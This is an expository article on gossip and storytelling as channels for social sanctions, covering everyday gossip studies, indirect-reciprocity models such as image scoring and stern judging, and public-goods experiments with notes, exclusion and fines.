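# Gossip and communal storytelling as channels for social sanctions

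## What gossip, stories and sanctions are

Gossip is talk that passes on information about someone who is absent or unaware of the talk. The everyday word suggests malice, but researchers also use it for kind and neutral talk. Psychologists, anthropologists and economists study gossip because every group has to deal with people who take more than they give, and gossiping about such people is usually less risky than punishing them openly. Listeners can find out who did what, what others thought of it and sometimes what happened next, so they can learn what a community punishes without first breaking one of its rules. Communal storytelling, in which someone tells a group about real or invented people, can teach some of the same lessons. The subject is now also relevant to language models, because developers train them on web text that includes a good deal of complaint, rumour and news about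 misconduct.

Suppose neighbours on a street hold a supper, with one portion for each household. Karl takes three. Ruth sees this but says nothing to him. The next day she tells Ines, who missed the supper.

The one-portion rule is a *norm*, a shared expectation about how people in a group ought to behave. A *sanction* is a penalty or reward that others attach to behaviour because it breaks or keeps a norm, so warmly thanking the household that took least would also be a sanction. If Ruth had told Karl off at the pot, that would have been a *direct sanction*, one that the offender receives in person, such as a fine or a blow. Ruth gossiped instead. Karl's *reputation* is what others believe about his past conduct and use in deciding how to treat him, and it has probably just got worse with Ines. If Ines later refuses Karl a favour because of how he treated the others at the supper, she is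 taking part in *indirect reciprocity*, in which cooperation lasts because people help those they know have helped others. If she keeps to one portion next time because of what she heard happened to Karl, that is *vicarious learning*, learning from what happened to someone else.

Researchers define gossip differently, which affects how much of it they count. *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* (Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues, 2021) requires a sender, a receiver and a target who is absent or unaware of the content. The psychologist Megan Robbins told Sanford in *Do Tell!* that she counts any talk about someone who is not present, which she thinks is probably the broadest definition. Under both definitions, "Karl has bought a bicycle" is gossip if Karl is elsewhere. It is not gossip under the definition in *Gossip as an effective and low-cost form of punishment*, a 2012 commentary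 by Feinberg, Cheng and Willer, which limits the term to evaluative information.

### Act, judgement and consequence

Suppose Ruth tells Ines that Karl took three portions, that it was greedy of him, and that the organisers have left him off the list for next month. *Sanction information* is what a report tells its audience about an act, how people judged it and what happened to the actor as a result. Ruth's report includes all three, but any of them can be missing, and what Ines learns depends on which.

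If Ruth says only that Karl took three portions, Ines has to judge that for herself, which she can do if she already knows the rule. A newcomer to the street can't, and might suppose that the cook was urging everybody to take seconds. Robbins gave Sanford an example of useful gossip that contains a judgement and advice but no act: "Look out for that guy. He's out for himself." Somebody who heard this about Karl would be more careful with him but would learn almost nothing about the rule on portions. If Ines hears only that the organisers have dropped Karl, she knows he was sanctioned but has to guess why, and may conclude that he insulted the cook.

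Consequences are probably the part most often missing, because people often talk before anyone knows what the consequences will be. Ruth talks the next day, before the organisers have met, so Ines learns that people disapprove but not what their disapproval leads to. If Ruth had instead said "He took three and nobody minded", her account would have had all three parts, and Ines would have gathered that the street does not enforce its rule, or no longer has one.

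### How much people gossip, and how harshly

Robbins and her colleague Alexander Karan measured everyday gossip from recordings. As Warren (2019), in *UC Riverside study busts myths about gossip*, reported, they used data from five studies in which 467 people aged 18 to 58 wore a device that sampled about a tenth of their conversation. Research assistants then marked the talk about people who were not present and found 4,003 instances. Gossip took up about 14% of conversation, or 52 minutes a day on average, and acquaintances outnumbered celebrities as its subject by roughly nine to one. Three quarters of it was neutral. The assistants classed 604 instances as negative and 376 as positive, about 15% and 9% of the total. (Warren writes that negative gossip was twice as common as positive, but those counts give a ratio of about 1.6.)

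Feinberg and colleagues cite Robin Dunbar's estimate that gossip makes up 65% of all spoken communication, far more than Robbins's 14%. Robbins already counts every mention of an absent person as gossip, so a stricter definition could only lower her figure. Dunbar's estimate probably includes other kinds of social talk.

The other large source is a diary study. For ten days in 2018, Dores Cruz and colleagues sent 309 Dutch adults four text messages a day. Each message linked to a survey where participants reported whether, since the previous survey, they had told or heard something about a person who was absent or unaware of it. The researchers avoided the word "gossip". They obtained 5,284 descriptions of gossip from 9,923 responses. Participants rated 35.9% of these descriptions as negative, 32.6% as positive and 31.5% as neutral.

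The two studies differ sharply on tone, probably mostly because they used different methods. A recorder picks up passing remarks, such as that somebody's sister has moved house, which few people would remember to report three hours later. A participant who knows everyone involved can also hear a barb that a research assistant misses, and the diary study counted only the exact midpoint of its seven-point scale as neutral. But people may keep their nastier gossip from researchers, as Dores Cruz and colleagues acknowledge, so even 36% could be an underestimate.

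The gossip most relevant to sanctions, about people who had broken a social norm or rule, made up only 14.8% of the diary reports. Those reports were nearly two points more negative on the seven-point scale than other gossip, and showed the target as about two points less trustworthy. This suggests that people who talk about a broken norm tend to make their judgement plain. Neither study reports how often the speaker also mentioned what happened to the offender afterwards.

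Talk about broken norms is a minor part of gossip, but gossip was at least as common a response to broken norms as any other in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Molho, Tybur and colleagues, 2020). For two weeks, 257 Dutch adults reported the norm violations they encountered and how they responded. They told someone else in the offender's absence after 44.1% of violations, confronted the offender after 35.4% and avoided the offender after 34.8% (one violation could draw several responses). Gossip's lead came partly from cases in which the participant was not present. Among those physically present, confrontation was about as common as gossip, at 42.6% against 45.9%.

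### Learning and losing standing without a confrontation

The phrase "without direct punishment" can mean that Ines learns the rule although nobody has punished her, or that Karl loses standing although nobody has confronted him. The two often happen together, but either can happen alone. Ines may have known the rule about portions all her life, in which case she learns only about Karl. Or Ruth may tell a roomful of children about a greedy man who never lived. The children can still learn from the story, but there is no one to lose standing, which is the main difference between gossip and an invented story as far as sanctions go.

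The diary study provides some evidence on the loss of standing. Participants first rated their relationships with the 15 people they dealt with most, which let Dores Cruz and colleagues compare, in 335 cases, how much a listener valued someone before and after hearing gossip about them. The less trustworthy the gossip made the person appear, the less the listener valued them, the less willing the listener was to go out of their way to help them, and the more inclined to avoid them. Trustworthiness had no significant relation to the listener's intention to confront them. This pattern fits a loss of standing without confrontation, though the study was observational and measured intentions, so it can't show that any favours actually stopped. Listeners also tended to believe the gossip, rating it 6.37 on average on a scale where 7 meant definitely true, and hearing it from more sources made no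 measurable difference, so Karl could lose standing in the same way over portions he never took.

Molho and Wu point out in *Direct Punishment and Indirect Reputation-Based Tactics to Intervene Against Offenses* that offenders do not learn directly from gossip or ostracism what they did wrong, which is a drawback if the aim is to change Karl's conduct. Karl may notice that Ines has turned cool and never connect it with the pot. Molho and Wu expect the threat of gossip to work better, because it gives people a reason to protect their reputations beforehand. They also suggest that witnesses may gossip first to coordinate and then leave one of them to confront the offender, in which case gossip would only postpone the direct sanction.

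Written accounts can reach people who will never meet Karl and can do nothing to him. Text used to train a language model is an extreme case. In *pretraining*, the first stage, developers adjust the model to predict the next token (a piece of text) across a web corpus, a large collection of text from web pages. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant, often using ratings from people or automated systems. A model might learn about sanctions during pretraining without this affecting its conduct.

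### Whether gossip is itself a punishment

Feinberg and colleagues would say that Ruth has already punished Karl by talking to Ines. They were responding to Francesco Guala, who had argued that laboratory experiments in which people pay to punish cheats reveal a motive to punish, but do not show that people make such sacrifices elsewhere. They agreed, and added that people outside the laboratory act on this motive by gossiping. In the experiments they describe, people who had watched someone behave selfishly felt frustration and bodily arousal, which eased once they had warned that person's next partner. Participants would even spend their own earnings to pass on the warning. On this account, gossip works by leading listeners to avoid the offender and by deterring people who fear being talked about. It matters to the argument that gossip is only a small burden on the gossiper, because costly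 punishment invites a second round of free-riding, in which everyone gains from Karl being disciplined but would rather leave the task to someone else.

Molho and Wu also class gossip and ostracism as indirect punishment. They define punishment as responding to an offence in a way that harms the offender, whether or not the aim is to change anyone's behaviour.

One can also see gossip as information that others may or may not act on. *Gossip as a Burdened Virtue* (Alfano and Robinson, 2017) describes it as a way for oppressed people to warn others by privately naming their oppressors. A warning is for the listener's benefit. Ruth may simply want Ines to get to the pot early next month, and care little what happens to Karl.

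The evidence on when people gossip does not clearly show whether they do it to punish or to warn. Molho and colleagues found gossip more likely when the offence seemed more wrong, when the witness had less power relative to the offender and when the witness valued the offender less. A cautious punisher would behave this way, but so would someone who wanted to warn friends about dangerous people. The experiments with the selfish player have the same weakness, because the listener was the person who stood to lose by not knowing.

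For *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) asked 22,863 people in 57 countries to rate the appropriateness of various offences and possible responses to them. *The Power of Tolerance vs. Unselfishness as a Cultural Determinant of Cooperation* describes one offence that was very close to Karl's: in an animation, four triangles take small circles from a common store one at a time, until the purple triangle takes all the rest at once. The less appropriate participants found an act, the more appropriate they found gossip, confrontation and ostracism in response. That supports counting gossip as an expression of disapproval. But gossip got higher ratings in the countries where physical confrontation and ostracism got lower ones. Eriksson and colleagues suggest, in a passage quoted in Smith School of Business' *Why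 Gossip is a Superpower of Norm Enforcement*, that people may think of confrontation and ostracism as punishment and see gossip differently. Because participants rated appropriateness, this is an interpretation and only indirect evidence about how people use the word "punishment".

This dispute is partly about words, but it also raises the factual question of how Karl is harmed. Ines's low opinion of him may already be a loss, as it would be to many people. Beyond that, he loses only what Ines and others then withhold from him. In the first of Feinberg's two routes, listeners avoid the offender, and deterrence presumably works largely because people expect this. It seems clearest to say that Ruth's remark expresses disapproval and gives Ines grounds for a sanction, and that most of the sanction occurs if Ines acts on it.

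If Ines hears about the three portions as a joke about Karl's appetite, she may repeat it all week and still invite him to supper. *Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation* disputes the standard picture of gossip as a highly effective sanction with almost no downside for the gossiper. It argues that people gossip mostly for enjoyment, and that such talk does little to reputations unless people are thinking about norms. The claim that gossipers face almost no downside is also doubtful. Feinberg and colleagues themselves list retaliation and damage to the gossiper's own reputation among the risks, and *Silence Is Golden* describes a widely shared norm against talking behind people's backs, which can keep even close friends from passing things on.

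## How reputation can sustain cooperation without a punisher

If Ines refuses Karl a favour because of the three portions, she sanctions him without giving anything up, and she avoids the effort of helping him. Theorists of indirect reciprocity ask whether refusals like hers are enough to keep people helping one another when nobody makes a sacrifice to punish those who don't.

Researchers usually use the *donation game* to study how reputation sustains cooperation. Two people meet, and one of them, the donor, can give up an amount c so that the other, the recipient, gains a larger amount b. If the donor refuses, neither of them gains or loses anything. The two never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour. A group in which donors always helped would do well, since over time each member would receive b about as often as they gave up c. But a donor does better in any single meeting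 by refusing, and if nobody else will hear of it, she has no selfish reason to help.

### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave each player an *image score* that everyone could see. It rose by one when the player helped someone and fell by one when the player refused. Each player had a threshold and helped only recipients whose score reached it. In one simulation, 100 players started with a random mix of thresholds, had an average of 2.5 meetings each per generation, and left offspring in proportion to what they had earned. After 166 generations, the only strategy left was to help anyone with a score of zero or higher. Since everyone was born with a score of zero, players with this strategy helped newcomers and turned away those who had refused more often than they had helped.

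Nowak and Sigmund also derived a condition for cooperation from a simpler version, in which a player's image depends only on what they last did as a donor. A short calculation gives the idea. Suppose everyone except Ruth helps any recipient unless they know that this recipient refused last time. Ruth is now a donor, and later she will need help from one other person, who has a chance q of knowing what she did. If she helps now, she pays c, and the later donor will help her whether or not he has heard about it, so she gets b. If she refuses, she keeps c, but the later donor will help only if he hasn't heard, so she can expect (1 − q)b. Helping therefore adds qb to what she can expect later. It pays when qb > c, which is the same as

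q > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the later donor must have more than a one in three chance of knowing what Ruth did. If the favour is worth ten times its cost, a chance above one in ten is enough.

Gossip can be wrong, so suppose that a share e of reports turn the facts round, describing help as refusal and refusal as help. If Ruth has helped, she now loses b when the later donor has heard a false report, which has probability qe. If she has refused, she loses b when he has heard a true one, which has probability q(1 − e). Helping adds the difference to what she can expect, so it pays when

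q(1 − 2e)b > c.

If a tenth of reports are false, q has to exceed about 0.42 instead of 0.33. The error rate e counts twice because false reports both harm people who helped and protect people who refused. Once a third of reports are false, Ruth has nothing to gain by helping, even if everybody hears about it.

Both conditions assume, for simplicity, that exactly one later donor judges each act. If two did, Ruth would have twice as much to lose by refusing, and the threshold of one in three would fall to one in six. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, chance decides whether a player is next a donor or a recipient, so an act may be judged several times or not at all. In a long game the average is one, so the condition is the same. In a short game some players never face the consequences, and Nowak and Sigmund found that the average number of rounds must also exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), which is five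 when b = 3, c = 1 and q = 1/2.

Gossip most obviously helps by raising q, the probability of knowing another player's reputation. In further simulations, about ten randomly chosen players saw each act and nobody passed the news on. Cooperative strategies made up an average of 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Ten observers are half of the smallest group but only a tenth of the largest, and the cost-to-benefit ratio of helping, c/b, was also a tenth. Nowak and Sigmund suggested that language had helped this kind of cooperation to evolve because people can learn about others by talking as well as by watching.

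However, the condition on q does not hold in every model. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* treats reputation and helpfulness as matters of degree. There, incomplete information mainly affected how the group approached its final state and did not change the overall conclusion about cooperation.

### Why it isn't enough to judge acts

Ruth's calculation did not depend on who the recipient was. If qb is greater than c, she gains by helping anybody, including Karl, whom she knows to have refused others. If she turns him away, a later donor who looks only at acts will see a refusal and turn her away too. So Ruth loses by refusing Karl, as Nowak and Sigmund recognised. But if everyone reasoned this way and helped Karl, he could go on taking without giving.

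Something like this happened in their longer simulations, where about one offspring in a thousand adopted a random new strategy. Players who helped everyone gradually replaced discriminating players. Defectors then exploited the generous players and took over, until discriminating players displaced them and the cycle began again. Errors make matters worse, because a donor who meant to help but failed looks like a refuser, and so do the people who then refuse her. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, Leimar and Hammerstein, and Panchanathan and Boyd, showed that image scoring can't stabilise cooperation once players make such errors.

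The usual fix is to consider who an act affected when judging it. In a rule that the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, people keep their good standing as long as they help others in good standing, and they may refuse to help anyone else without losing it. The table shows how an observer judges the donor under image scoring and under two rules of this kind.

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
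|---|---|---|---|
| Helps someone good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses someone good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps someone bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses someone bad | Bad | Good | Good |

Under simple standing, Ruth can refuse to help Karl, who has a bad reputation, without damaging her own. Under stern judging, she has to refuse him to keep her good reputation, so she has a reason to discriminate that she lacks under image scoring.

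Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically through rules of this kind, including more complex ones in which observers also consider what they already thought of the donor. They found eight strategies that maintain cooperation and resist defectors when reputations are simply good or bad, as Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues recount in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018). Researchers call these strategies the *leading eight*, which include simple standing and stern judging. Under all eight, helping a good person earns a good reputation and refusing to help a good person earns a bad one. The strategies differ in how observers judge the treatment of people with bad reputations.

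These rules require more information than image scoring. An observer who counts refusals only needs to hear that Ruth refused Karl. Under simple standing, the observer also has to know what Karl had done. Without that information, they may mistake a justified refusal for meanness.

### How disagreement spreads

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone in the group always agrees about who is good. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares this to having a central authority that watches everyone and assigns reputations. Without one, people can form different opinions of the same person, which causes problems for the richer rules. Suppose Ruth believes that Karl is bad and Ines believes that he is good. Ruth follows the rule and refuses to help him. Ines sees her turn away a good man and now thinks badly of her. If Ines later refuses to help Ruth,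 anyone who still thinks well of Ruth will think badly of Ines. A disagreement about Karl can therefore spread to other people's reputations even though everyone follows the same rule.

Hilbe and colleagues simulated this for each of the leading eight. Their players saw 90% of interactions and misperceived 5% of those they saw. Under stern judging, players' opinions of one another eventually became random. Under another of the eight, called judging, players came to think badly of everybody. The researchers also analyzed a group in which everyone thought well of each other except for a single disagreement. If nobody made another mistake, the group was sure to recover under some of the rules, but under others it could end with everyone thinking badly of everyone else.

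Hilbe and colleagues then let players in groups of 50 copy whichever strategies were earning most, with help worth five times as much to the recipient as the helper gave up. Each of the leading eight competed against unconditional helpers and unconditional defectors. Against four of them, including simple standing and stern judging, defectors dominated the population more than 99% of the time. Judging survived half the time, but its followers never helped anyone. Two others were in use less than a third of the time. Only *consistent standing* did well, and was in use 89% of the time. It resembles stern judging except that two people in bad standing should help each other. Even when consistent standing was common, average cooperation rarely exceeded 65%.

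Most of the rules failed, which the simple condition on q would not have predicted. With q = 0.9, e = 0.05 and a benefit of 5 for a cost of 1, q(1 − 2e)b is about 4, four times the required value. Players had plenty of information, nearly all of it accurate, but the condition leaves out what happens when observers disagree about whether a refusal was justified.

### How gossip restores agreement

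Theorists had often justified the assumption of agreement by saying that people gossip, without working out how much gossip agreement would require. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023) calculated this in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*. In their model, each person first judges every donor privately by watching how that donor treated one randomly chosen recipient. People then gossip in rounds, and in each round everyone picks a random member of the group and adopts that member's opinion of the person under discussion. After T rounds in a group of N people, the chance that two people disagree is exp(−τ) times what it was before the gossip, where τ = T/N.

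Without gossip, stern judging always ended in universal defection in this model, however large the benefit of helping. With enough gossip, a population of discriminators became stable. How much is enough depends on R, the ratio b/c, and on two error rates, u for misjudging an act and v for failing to help when one meant to. Two conditions have to hold. First, R must exceed

R* = 1/[(1 − 2u)(1 − v)],

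which is the ratio that cooperation requires even when everyone agrees. The factor 1 − 2u has the same origin as the 1 − 2e in Ruth's calculation. Second, τ must exceed

τ* = log{[2 − R/(R − 1/(2(1 − u)))] × R/(R − R*)}.

If b = 3, c = 1 and both error rates are 2%, τ* is about 0.21, so gossip has to remove only about a fifth of the disagreement that private judgement leaves behind. In a group of 100, this takes 21 rounds in which every member consults somebody about every other member. In a group of 1,000, it takes about 210. Kawakatsu and colleagues also considered gossip from a single source, a randomly chosen person whom each of the others consults with probability Q. They showed that this has the same effect on agreement when τ = −log(1 − Q²). For τ = 0.21, Q is about 0.43 whatever the size of the group, so one well-known gossip can replace a great many conversations. *Indirect reciprocity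 under opinion synchronization* (2024) reaches the same critical amount of gossip from a more general framework.

This process helps cooperation even though nobody learns anything new about the facts. A person who adopts a neighbour's opinion is as likely to replace a correct view with a mistaken one as the other way round. Cooperation benefits because people who share a view of Karl will also agree on whether Ruth was right to refuse him.

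Gossip was less effective when people sometimes passed on the opposite of what they had heard. The group then needed more gossip to reach stability, and the benefit of helping had to be larger even if the gossip went on for ever. Cooperation needed less gossip when errors tended to make people sound better than they were. A slight bias towards making people sound worse did harm, but a strong one could help when errors were frequent, because people ended up agreeing with one another.

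The model probably makes gossip look more effective than it is, because everyone in it is equally likely to talk to everyone else. If Karl's friends talk mainly to each other and Ruth's friends do the same, the members of each group may come to agree among themselves but disagree more firmly with the other group.

Other researchers have looked for solutions that don't need gossip. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) replaced the labels "good" and "bad" with graded scores, so that one misjudged act need not ruin a person's reputation. Plotkin's group later showed that observers can sustain cooperation by considering several of a person's acts and forgiving some bad ones, a method they call "look twice, forgive once" (reported in Lab Manager).

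### Why anyone bothers to gossip

All of these models assume that people gossip, but gossiping takes time, and gossipers give away information they might have benefited from keeping to themselves. "What's in it for gossipers?" the psychologist Michele Gelfand asked in an interview with Stanford University (2024). If Ruth warns Ines about Karl, Ines gets the warning and the whole street benefits when Karl behaves better, but only Ruth has given up her time.

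In *Explaining the evolution of gossip*, Gelfand, Xinyue Pan and their colleagues simulated agents who could change both how they cooperated and whether they gossiped. They argue that people treat a known gossip well because of what she might say about them. Gossipers therefore receive more cooperation than people who keep quiet, so others start gossiping too, which keeps information about reputations circulating. Some agents instead cooperated only with those who did not gossip, a strategy that Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law describes as the "reverse opportunist" in *Simulating Gossip as a Means of Conveying Information and Boosting Cooperation*. Agents tended to abandon this strategy over time, along with unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection.

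In *The Role of Gossip in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Pan (2021) used an earlier version of the model and likewise found that people managed their reputations by cooperating more with gossipers. If this is right, Ruth benefits from gossiping even if Ines never does anything about Karl, because Karl will cooperate more with Ruth to protect his reputation.

This explanation depends on people knowing who gossips. In a diary study, Dores Cruz and colleagues found that people shared information in ways that minimised the risk of retaliation from the person discussed, which suggests that they often want to keep a particular remark from its target. Someone can still be known as a gossip even if others don't know what she said on a particular occasion. But a person who gossips so discreetly that nobody suspects it would get none of the advantage that Pan and her colleagues describe. The advantage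 also exists only where people already act on reputations, so it explains how gossip could spread and persist better than it explains how gossip began.

### Honesty, and the group where nobody helps

*Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* points out that explanations linking gossip to cooperation are valid only if gossip contains real information. Most of the models above assume that it does, or allow for errors that affect everyone equally, but lies are more selective. Suppose that slander affects a share s of the reports about people who helped, and whitewash affects a share w of the reports about people who refused. The factor 1 − 2e in Ruth's calculation then becomes 1 − s − w. If Karl has loyal friends who cover up nearly all his refusals, w is close to one for him, and he has no reason to help anybody, even if gossip about the rest of the street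 is accurate.

Motives therefore matter a good deal. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* describes a simulation in which each player talked to their current partner about their previous one, and what they said depended on why they were gossiping. The title gives the main result. The players never considered whether the gossiper was reliable, so they were easy to mislead, though perhaps not much easier than the Dutch diarists, who believed most of what they heard. Listeners who do become suspicious may stop listening. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) mentions two simulation studies in which players could fake their own reputations or misrepresent other people's, and tended to ignore outside information once it became unreliable. Ignoring gossip protects listeners from lies, but it leaves Ruth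 with the same incentives as if nobody had heard about her. According to *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, it is still unclear how much dishonesty a reputation system can withstand before it breaks down.

Complete honesty would not guarantee cooperation. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about language-model agents that gossip, analyses a donation game in which a donor can give up c to provide a recipient with b, and the recipient then tells everyone what the donor did. Players alternate between giving and receiving, and they value a payoff in the next round at some fraction of the same payoff now. If the game has no fixed end and that fraction is at least c/b, cooperation can be an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by departing from it alone. If everyone knows which round is the last, cooperation fails. The last donor has no future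 payoffs to protect and will refuse, so the donor before has nothing to gain by helping, and so on back to the first round.

Even in the game without a fixed end, universal refusal is also an equilibrium, whatever people announce. If nobody takes reputations into account, a good one brings no benefit, and each donor does best to refuse. Ruth's calculation assumed that every other donor would act on what he knew about her. If only a share x of them do, helping benefits her only when qxb > c. With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 1/2, more than two thirds of donors must act on reputations. A few people who begin to reward helpers in a group of refusers will lose by it unless enough others begin at about the same time. Accurate gossip doesn't remove this obstacle, because people in such a group would learn from it only that everybody refuses, which gives them no reason to help.

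## Experiments that add gossip to cooperation games

Researchers can measure how readily people act on what they hear about others. They have volunteers play cooperation games and let some of them write to one another about the other players. The volunteers are usually strangers who know each other only by code names, and they play for a few euros or dollars.

### Comments in place of observation

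In *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity* (2007), Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues tested whether reading a comment about someone can replace watching what that person does. Fourteen groups of nine students played a donation game on computers. In some rounds, donors saw six of the recipient's earlier choices. In others, they saw only a short comment by another student who had seen some or all of those choices. At the end, the students rated the comments from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive).

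Sommerfeld's dissertation, *Behaviour from an Evolutionary Point of View* (2008), gives the results in full. The students wrote honestly, giving better comments to players who had helped more often. Donors also helped more after comments they rated as favourable. But much of the information was lost between writer and reader, whose ratings of the same comment agreed only loosely. When donors saw the record itself, the share who helped rose from about 27% for recipients who had never helped to about 79% for those who always had. When they saw only a comment, it rose from about 48% to 60%, a trend too weak to distinguish from chance. On these figures, someone who never helped would receive help much more often if donors read a comment about them instead of seeing their record.

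This may have happened because some comments drew on only two of the six choices, and readers couldn't tell which. Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski (2008) removed that doubt in *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness*, a follow-up with 132 students in Kiel and Vienna in which every writer saw all six choices. Each student met the same recipient three times without knowing it, once with the full record, once with a single comment and once with three comments by different writers. With a single comment, donors now distinguished between generous and mean recipients about as well as they did with the record, and with three comments they did better. It is surprising that comments worked better than the record they described, and since that result rests on only six group averages, it may be partly due to chance.

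The 2007 experiment also included rounds in which donors saw all six of the recipient's choices together with a comment, supposedly about the same choices, that the experimenters had written. Donors helped 75% of the time when the comment was favourable, 62% when there was no comment, and 50% when it was unfavourable. Sommerfeld and his colleagues had expected donors to ignore the comment, since it told them nothing new about what the recipient had done. The students seem to have partly adopted a stranger's opinion even with the facts in front of them, much as people in Kawakatsu's model come to agree by adopting one another's opinions. Sommerfeld and his colleagues suggest that people don't want to depart from the view of their group.

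Donors paid much less attention to who had written a comment. In other rounds, the experimenters added a favourable or unfavourable remark about the comment's author. Sommerfeld found that these remarks had no significant effect on helping, although the test was easily sensitive enough to detect an effect as large as the one above. Donors' response could be reasonable, since someone who rarely helps may still tell the truth about others.

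In the follow-up, student donors who read conflicting comments mostly went with the majority. They helped 32% of the time after two unfavourable comments and one favourable one, and 71% of the time after two favourable comments and one unfavourable one. A single lie therefore has limited influence as long as most of the other comments are accurate. Donors who read three unfavourable comments still helped about half the time, and Sommerfeld and colleagues suspect that these donors could not believe anyone was that bad.

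### Notes about people who give too little

The supper at which Karl took three portions involved a whole group, so it is closer to a *public goods game*. Each player receives some points and decides how many to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and shares it equally among the players, whatever each gave.

In *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* (Feinberg, Willer and Schultz, 2014), 216 people played in groups of four. Each player received 10 points per round, worth 2.5 cents each, and could contribute them to a fund that was doubled and split equally among the group. Because players got back only half a point for each point they put in, each earned most by giving nothing, although the group would double its money if everyone gave everything.

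All participants played three versions of the game for six rounds each, in an order that varied between sessions. They changed groups after every round and never met the same person twice within a version. After each round, they saw what everybody in their group had given. The basic version had no other features. In the gossip version, players could then send a note about one groupmate to that person's next group. In the third version, the next group could also vote to exclude someone after reading the notes.

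| Version | Average given in round one (out of 10) | Average given over six rounds (out of 60) | Trend over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.9 | 17.5 | Falling |
| Gossip | 6.0 | 29.8 | Falling |
| Gossip with exclusion | 6.8 | 42.9 | Rising |

Gossip alone raised contributions by about 12 points out of 60, or about two points per round over six rounds. Players sent notes at 85% of their opportunities, and they sent more notes about people who had given less relative to the group. Roughly half of the average gap was already present in the first round, before anyone had received a note, presumably because players were responding to the prospect that someone would write about them.

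Feinberg told Parker (2014), in *Stanford research*, that groups whose members can gossip sustain cooperation better than groups whose members can't. The comparison is fair, but contributions in the gossip version were still falling when the game ended, though less steeply than in the basic version. One reason may be that players could do little with what they read. In a donation game, a player can refuse to help one person and go on helping everyone else. In a public goods game, a player who reads that a group member has contributed little can protect herself only by giving less, which also hurts the two members who have done nothing wrong. Feinberg and colleagues likewise suggest that notes about low contributors made readers afraid of exploitation. If so, an accurate warning can reduce cooperation when listeners can't respond to the low contributor alone.

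### Excluding people from the group

The vote to exclude let players sanction a specific person. If two or more members of a new group voted against the same person, that person sat out the round and earned nothing. When this happened, the experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.5 instead of 2, so a player who put in a point still got half a point back.

Players sat out 15% of the time in this version, and Feinberg and colleagues counted their contributions in those rounds as zero, so the people who played must have given about 8.4 points out of 10 on average. People who had worse notes written about them were more likely to be excluded, and the notes statistically accounted for the link between giving little and being voted out. No group excluded its highest contributor.

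Excluded players gave about 2.9 points more in the round after their exclusion than in the round before it, while other players gave 0.3 more over the same period. Feinberg and colleagues concluded that exclusion had pushed selfish players to conform. They also reported that returning players' contributions often did not differ significantly from everyone else's, although one of the four comparisons showed a significant difference and two others came close to significance.

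A more basic problem with saying that exclusion caused the change is that the experimenters did not exclude players at random. People who have given unusually little in one round will tend to give more later even if nobody reacts. Low contributors who escaped the vote would have been a better comparison group than all the players who stayed in. Some earlier studies found that exclusion makes people less helpful. Feinberg and colleagues attribute the difference to the cost of exclusion in their game, which made it expensive to return and behave spitefully.

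Players who gave nothing could normally keep their ten points, but excluded players lost theirs. By contrast, if the organisers leave Karl off the supper list, he can still eat at home. The experiment fined players as well as excluding them, and the fine might account for part of the rise in contributions.

Exclusion also lowered the groups' earnings in the early rounds, because they lost a contributor and had a smaller multiplier. The exclusion version produced the highest individual earnings only by round five and the highest group earnings only by round six. After three rounds, exclusion would have looked wasteful. Earnings were still rising at the end, so a longer game might have shown a greater benefit.

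### Gossip compared with paid punishment

In *Gossip Versus Punishment*, Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016) compared gossip with the kind of punishment that economists usually study, in which players pay to reduce someone else's earnings. They recruited 265 Americans online for four rounds of a public goods game with the same basic rules, again with new groupmates each round. Some participants could send free notes about their groupmates to those people's next groups. Others could fine groupmates, paying one point for every three they took away. A third set could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

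The option to send notes raised average contributions from 6.4 to 7.4 points out of 10, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The option to fine raised them from 6.6 to 7.2, which is well within the range of chance, although fines seemed to work better in the last two rounds. Wu and colleagues concluded that gossip was more effective than punishment. They based this on the gossip condition differing more from the control condition (by 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 0.17 for punishment). That is weak support for a ranking, especially since four rounds gave people little time to learn from being fined.

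The results for earnings are clearer. Over four rounds, players would have earned 40 points if nobody had contributed anything and 80 if everyone had contributed everything. The differences between conditions that Wu and colleagues reported imply the following average totals.

| | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| Without notes | 63 | 49 |
| With notes | 67 | 62 |

Players who could fine but not gossip lost most of what they gained by cooperating. The option to gossip raised earnings by about eight points on average, with a gain of about 13 points where players could also fine and only about three where they couldn't. The three-point difference could easily be chance, since such comparisons had a standard error of about three points. So the experiment mainly shows that gossip spares people the cost of fines, and it provides little evidence that gossip alone raises earnings.

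Wu and colleagues found that players who could both gossip and fine assigned about 0.5 deduction points per round, compared with 1.2 among players who could only fine. This fits the idea that people substitute gossip for punishment, at least when gossip is free and its target can't retaliate.

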